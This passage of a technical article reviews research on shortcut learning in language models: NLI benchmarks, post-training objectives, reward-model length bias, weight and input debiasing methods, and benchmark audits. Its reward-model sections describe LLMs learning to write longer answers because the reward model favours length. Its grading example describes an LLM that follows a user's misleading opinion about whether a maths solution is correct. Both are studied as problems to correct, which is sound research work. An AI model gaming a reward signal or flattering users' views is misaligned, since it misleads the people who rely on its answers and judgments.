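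Tu and colleagues trace both results to counterexamples in the training data. In MNLI, they counted 727 pairs that are not entailments even though the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. When they removed the non-entailed pairs with the most word overlap, amounting to 6.4% of the data, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance on HANS, like the model without pre-training. Removing the same number of random examples did no harm. Pre-training seems to help a model learn from a small minority of examples, but the model still needs those examples.

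The Quora data has 247 comparable pairs, which is probably too few for models to learn a harder distinction. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS, accuracy quickly reached 100%. With about 12,000 PAWS pairs, it rose slowly and ended near 90%. HANS sentences are built from templates and average 9.2 words, while PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have a more complex structure.

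Rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A researcher who stops training when the ordinary validation score stops improving will therefore stop too early. Longer training requires no knowledge of the shortcut, so any debiasing method ought to beat it as a baseline.

Research on debiasing objectives still often uses small models. In August 2026, *UNMASK* reported that a product of experts built on patterns its method discovered automatically raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed word-overlap pairs in HANS from 9.5% to 54.3%. The standard deviation over three runs was 18.9 points, so scores in this category are as unstable as in 2019.

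### Large models on incomplete sentences

Tu and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about an LLM that was not fine-tuned on MNLI, because any shortcuts it has must come from other training. One way to test such a model is to remove words from the questions. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deletes the nouns or the verbs from NLI examples and measures how much of a model's accuracy above chance remains. All figures below are percentages.

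| Model | MNLI, intact | Kept without nouns | Kept without verbs | Adversarial NLI, intact | Kept without nouns | Kept without verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71 | 71.4 | 26 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 64 | 57.7 | 25 | 58 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 50 | 63.6 | 23 | 47 |

When nouns are removed from MNLI, GPT-4o keeps 56% of its above-chance accuracy and still labels about 60% of the pairs correctly. With the same removal on Adversarial NLI, a dataset designed to limit shortcuts, it keeps only 26% of its above-chance accuracy. The difference suggests that more of MNLI's answers can be guessed from shortcuts.

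Shortcuts don't explain all of the remaining accuracy, though. A sentence ending in "is sleeping" probably still contradicts one ending in "is not sleeping" after their nouns are removed. The models may also have seen MNLI during pre-training, which the paper's title calls "memorisation", because the dataset has been public since 2017.

Deleting words also changes how often a model gives each answer. Without nouns, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 65% of the MNLI pairs, up from 38%. Correcting for this preference reduces the drop in accuracy from 28.2 to 20.9 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears to keep only 22% of its above-chance accuracy before the correction, compared with 49% after it. The correction requires the model's score for each answer. Mistral Large 3 doesn't provide these scores, so its lower figures are not directly comparable.

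Some recent results on HANS, where half of the pairs are entailments, also largely reflect a preference for one answer. The fine-tuned baselines in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailment, so their accuracy was at most 55.3%. With an added Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph of who does what to whom in a sentence, the models switched to predicting non-entailment for about 87% of the pairs, which limits accuracy to about 63%. The graphs seem to have changed the models' preferred answer much more than their ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

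### Three objectives for post-training

Anyone can fine-tune an open LLM on a benchmark. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), for example, fine-tunes Llama-2-7B on MNLI and then tests it on HANS. In principle, such fine-tuning could use the earlier debiasing objectives. Developers also choose an objective when they post-train a model. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three common ones, none of which was designed to remove shortcuts.

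Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also learns from good and bad answers but doesn't need them in pairs.

Shuieh and colleagues planted patterns in the training data for maths word problems, questions about a document and writing under constraints. In one maths dataset, all correct answers lie between 1 and 5. One of its problems asks how many baseball cards a girl keeps, which is 20, and then adds an instruction to divide that number by 20, making the answer 1. In one document dataset, the correct answers always contain a date, whether or not the question calls for one. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training data, and the tests covered a wider range of questions.

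The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The first figure in each cell is for 10% and the second is for 90%.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 80.0 → 75.1 | 78.7 → 77.9 |
| Maths, certain words in the answer | 55.1 → 56.7 | 80.2 → 80.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 |
| Documents, certain words in the answer | 46.6 → 46.9 | 31.1 → 30.6 | 30.5 → 30.7 |
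| Documents, a date in the answer | 39.9 → 42.3 | 30.4 → 31.7 | 31.1 → 30.2 |
| Documents, answer late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.2 → 29.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 |
| Documents, always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.7 → 20.0 | 30.9 → 28.4 |
| Writing, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 38.4 → 39.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 |

On two other writing tasks, no method averaged more than 13.3%.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the preference methods are better for maths and SFT is better for questions about documents. But most of the difference between methods is already present when only 10% of the data has the pattern, so it has little to do with shortcuts. The change in scores as that share rises from 10% to 90% is more informative. SFT lost up to 36 points, while DPO lost at most 3.

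DPO may have been stable only because it changed the models less. SFT used a learning rate of 0.00002 for three passes, and DPO used 0.000003. The models had already been post-trained, so SFT may also have damaged their existing maths skills. The results table doesn't include the original models' scores, which would help settle both questions.

Unlearning changes the objective and also sorts the data. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that answer questions about images and sometimes report an object because the background is typical of it. In one version, images with the object but without the typical background go into a "retain" set, and images with the background but without the object go into a "forget" set. The simplest loss is

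−log P(correct answer on a retain example) + *λ* × log P(spurious answer on a forget example)

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether there is a boat in a picture of an empty harbour. Lowering this to 0.1 changes the second term from −0.11*λ* to −2.3*λ*. The term has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it and damage the model. A second loss keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's, and a third mainly penalises spurious answers whose probability is still high relative to the original model's. The paper reports fewer errors of this kind across several models.

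### Reward models that prefer long answers

Post-training often involves a reward model, which scores answers and learns from people's choices between pairs of them. Reinforcement learning then trains the LLM to produce answers with high scores. If *r* is the score, the usual assumption is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

If people tend to choose the longer answer, the reward model can learn length as a shortcut. The LLM then trains on the reward model's output and learns to write longer answers, so the shortcut affects the LLM's behavior as well as test scores.

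Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied a product of experts to this problem. Let *b* be the score from a bias-only model. Here the product amounts to adding the two models' score differences:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B) + *b*(A) − *b*(B))

Suppose the bias-only model scores the longer answer 2 points higher, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, and the main model is undecided. The gradient on the main model's score difference then has a size of 0.12 if people chose the longer answer and 0.88 if they chose the shorter one. Pairs in which the shorter answer won therefore have about seven times as much influence. (The formula that Shen and colleagues give normalises the combined scores first, but the principle is the same.)

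The bias-only model did not receive an answer's length directly. It was smaller than the main model, with 560 million parameters compared with 7 billion, and had a higher learning rate. Random noise added to its word vectors obscured the meaning of an answer but not its length. Both models trained together, and only the main one provided scores for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning made the Alpaca model's answers 34% longer on average with an ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the product of experts. Human judges preferred the answers from the product-of-experts version in 57.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half. A preference for longer answers can't explain this result, because these answers were shorter. However, the judges saw only a limited number of samples.

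The correlation between length and reward fell in all three models tested but did not disappear. The rank correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.24 in one model but only from 0.26 to 0.24 in another. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not eliminate length bias.

The bias-only model also probably learnt more than length. In a test with models of four sizes, its accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion. A small model can presumably detect length about as well as a large one, so the larger ones must have been using something else. At every size, the main model was less than one percentage point more accurate than the bias-only model. Weak models in NLI can also learn more than the bias when they are too capable.

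### Removing the shortcut from the reward model's input

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to remove the shortcut before they train the reward model. An encoder based on BERT turns each prompt and answer into two sets of numbers. One set may depend on a recorded shortcut, such as length or a certain phrase, and the other should be independent of it. The encoder's loss is

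reconstruction error + *β* × distance from the expected distribution + *λ* × dependence between the second set and the shortcut

The first term makes the two sets together hold enough information to reproduce the text. The second term keeps both sets close to a distribution that the method learns for each value of the shortcut. The third term would be zero if the second set were independent of the shortcut. The reward model then receives only the second set.

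Ng and colleagues prove that a model that fits the data perfectly recovers all the information in the second set and nothing from the first, provided the shortcut takes at least two values and affects the first set strongly enough. In simulated data, the recovered numbers matched the true ones with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

A second theorem covers shortcuts that nobody has recorded. It relies on differences between human judges, and requires that every judge cares about all the legitimate qualities and that no shortcut influences every judge. Answer length could easily break the second condition, because if all judges favour long answers, we can't tell from their choices whether length is a shortcut or a quality they legitimately value.

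Each experiment used a recorded shortcut other than length. In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied correct answers in training. In another, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. Ng and colleagues then tested each reward model on data in which the shortcut held to varying degrees, and reported its lowest accuracy. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

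| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47 | 31 |
| Invariance penalty, an earlier method | 54 | 34 |
| Only the numbers independent of the shortcut | 63 | 60 |

For shoe reviews, a reward model that received both sets of numbers reached 55%. So the new encoder accounted for 24 of the 29 points gained over the ordinary model, and leaving out the shortcut accounted for 5. Leaving it out had a clearer effect on a direct measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15. The final accuracies are still only 10 to 13 points above chance, and the encoder is much smaller than the models that developers use to score answers.

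### Cutting down a fine-tuning update

Two methods from 2026 work on a model that somebody has already trained. The first, by Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, edits the weights. For each weight matrix, they subtract the values before fine-tuning from those after it. They then split the difference into a sum of simple parts with a standard technique, singular value decomposition:

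Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction, *v*, in the layer's input and changes the output in one direction, *u*. The parts are ordered by size, *σ*. Sun and Troitskii keep only the largest parts and add them back to the original weights. If a matrix has 1,000 parts and they keep 10%, they discard the 900 smallest.

They tested three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on MNLI, FEVER, the Quora pairs and a set of online comments. Their measure was the gap in accuracy between examples that follow the shortcut and examples that go against it. In all 12 combinations, the method reduced the gap by between 23% and 68% while accuracy fell by less than 2 points. (The abstract claims up to a fivefold reduction, but 68% is only about threefold.)

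The method needs no labels for the shortcut, but Sun and Troitskii used validation data with labelled groups to choose the settings behind their reported results. They tried a range of settings and, for each model and dataset, reported the one that reduced the gap most with an acceptable loss of accuracy. The best setting kept between 5% and 20% of the parts, so a user without group labels would have to guess which setting to use.

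They suggest that the largest parts of the update contain the main patterns of the task and the smaller parts contain the shortcuts. Keeping only the smallest parts, or a random selection, worked worse than keeping the largest. But discarding most of an update also moves the model back towards its original state, which may have been less biased. In a test with film reviews, they put a marker in front of every negative training review. Cutting down the update raised accuracy from 51% to 87%, close to the original model's 88%, so here it had simply undone the fine-tuning.

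For the natural datasets, they concede that they can't tell how much of the benefit comes from removing the shortcut and how much from moving back towards the original model. Their explanation also fits poorly with the evidence that models learn shortcuts early and easily, since one might expect such shortcuts to produce some of the largest changes.

### Averaging over edited questions

The second method edits the input rather than the model's weights. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, illustrate it with an LLM that grades maths solutions and tends to agree with the user. The input ends with an opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". They create one version of the input for each possible opinion, get the LLM's prediction for each version and take a weighted average of the predictions.

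The best weights follow from a short proof. Let *c* be the content that matters for the label (the solution), *s* the shortcut (the opinion) and *Y* the label, which is 1 if the solution is correct. The proof assumes that the LLM has learnt its training distribution exactly, so that its prediction is P_train(*Y* = 1 | *c*, *s*), and that editing changes *s* but not *c*. The goal is the best prediction that doesn't depend on the shortcut, P(*Y* = 1 | *c*). By the law of total probability,

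P(*Y* = 1 | *c*) = Σ P_train(*s* | *c*) × P_train(*Y* = 1 | *c*, *s*)

where the sum runs over all values of *s*. The second factor is the LLM's prediction for the version with opinion *s*, so the first factor is the weight that version should get. Matton and colleagues also assume that the opinion and the solution are related only through the label, which gives

P_train(*s* | *c*) = Σ P_train(*s* | *y*) × P(*y* | *c*)

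with the sum over both labels *y*. The weight therefore depends on P_train(*s* | *y*), which is how often each opinion accompanied correct and incorrect solutions in the training data.

Suppose the user's opinion of a solution is either favourable or unfavourable, the user was right 90% of the time in training, and the solution has an 80% chance of being correct based on its content. The LLM then gives "correct" a probability of 0.97 with the favourable opinion and 0.31 with the unfavourable one. The favourable version gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and the unfavourable version gets 0.26, so the weighted average is 0.80, which matches the probability based on content. If the user had been right only 60% of the time, the favourable weight for the same solution would be 0.56.

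The two predictions aren't enough to determine the right weight. The LLM would also output 0.97 and 0.31 if half of the correct solutions and about 1.2% of the incorrect ones had come with a favourable opinion in training, and if this solution had a 47% chance of being correct based on its content. The right weight would then be 0.24 and the right average 0.47, which would reverse the verdict.

Equal weights avoid the problem but make the probabilities less accurate. In the first case, they would give 0.64 instead of 0.80. But under these assumptions, each opinion shifts the log-odds of every prediction by a fixed amount, the same relation that justifies a product of experts. Equal weights therefore rank solutions in the same order as the best prediction.

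Matton and colleagues also estimate the weights from the probability the LLM assigns to the text of each version. This works only if the LLM learnt the text and the labels from the same data. Their final method runs three checks on unlabelled test data and uses equal weights if any check fails.

They tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on maths grading and on telling attorneys from paralegals, where gender is the shortcut. They fine-tuned the models on data with a strong shortcut and reversed the shortcut in the test. The scores below are the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

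| Task and training | No correction | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, text and labels | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.688 |
| Maths, labels only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.791 |
| Maths, no fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.609 | 0.621 | not applicable |
| Occupation, text and labels | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, labels only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.814 | 0.945 |
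| Occupation, no fine-tuning | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.793 | not applicable |

The third row is the most relevant to how people usually evaluate LLMs. These models had no training on the planted data, but they followed the misleading opinions so closely that they scored 0.113. An LLM can evidently use shortcuts that it didn't learn from the planted data. Averaging over the opinions removed most of the effect, but the resulting score of 0.609 is still poor.

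The user has to know the shortcut and all its possible values, and query the model once for each value. The user also has to be able to edit the shortcut without changing anything else. This is easy when the shortcut is an opinion at the end of a question, but changing how many words two sentences share would usually change what they mean.

### A debiased model and an unrepaired benchmark

All of these methods change a model or its predictions. The benchmark stays the same, so any model that uses the shortcut still gets a higher score for it.

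An LLM's overall benchmark score doesn't show exactly how well it does on the items that a shortcut doesn't solve. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and a model that sees only part of each item gets 600 right. An LLM that sees everything scores 90%, so it gets 100 items wrong. If all 100 errors are among the 400 items that the partial-input model missed, the LLM got 75% of those 400 right. If all its errors are among the other 600, it got 100% of the 400 right.

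Suppose a debiased model ignores the shortcut and gets 85% of both groups right. It scores 85% overall and ranks below an LLM with 90%, even if that LLM got only 75% of the 400 harder items right. In this example, debiasing lowers the model's leaderboard rank even though it makes the model better at the task.

Repairing the benchmark starts with an audit. For multiple-choice tests, the equivalent of a hypothesis-only baseline is to show the model only the options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) examines how LLMs can answer without the question, and *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) studies the same problem. A model might exploit an artefact, such as the correct option tending to be the longest, or it might use abduction, which here means working out the missing question. If the options are Mercury, Venus, Earth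 and Jupiter, the question may well be which planet is the largest. Answering "Jupiter" then takes some knowledge of astronomy, but it doesn't show that the model can use the question.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, tries to separate the two. It prompts an LLM to choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question. A second prompt checks whether the guess matches the original question, or whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the original too. A match suggests abduction but doesn't prove it, because the LLM might have chosen the answer using some other cue and made up a plausible question afterwards.

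Prompting can only reveal cues that an LLM already responds to. Finding patterns specific to one benchmark may require training, and many new benchmarks have no training set. Their designers can train on the test set instead. They divide it into ten parts, train a partial-input model on nine (withholding the images, if the benchmark has them), and use it to predict the tenth. They repeat this until every item has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. The resulting accuracy measures how well a model can score by using the benchmark's own patterns without the evidence it is supposed to need.

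Deleting every item that the partial-input model gets right is a crude repair. With four options per item, some of the 600 correct answers would be lucky guesses. If the model can answer *k* items from the partial input and guesses the rest, then *k* + (1,000 − *k*)/4 = 600, so *k* is about 467, and deletion would discard about 133 sound items that the model guessed correctly. As with MNLI-hard, the same cue might point in the opposite direction in the remaining 400 items. The smaller test is also less precise, with a sampling error of about 2 points for a score of 75%, compared with about 1 point for a score of 90% on the full test.

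Reporting the two groups separately keeps all the items and takes almost no extra work. For a more thorough repair, similar to FEVER-Symmetric, designers could write several questions for the same options. They could ask which of the four planets is the largest, which is the closest to the Sun, which is the hottest and which has oceans of liquid water on its surface. Each planet is then the right answer exactly once, so a model that sees only the options and always picks the same one scores 25%.
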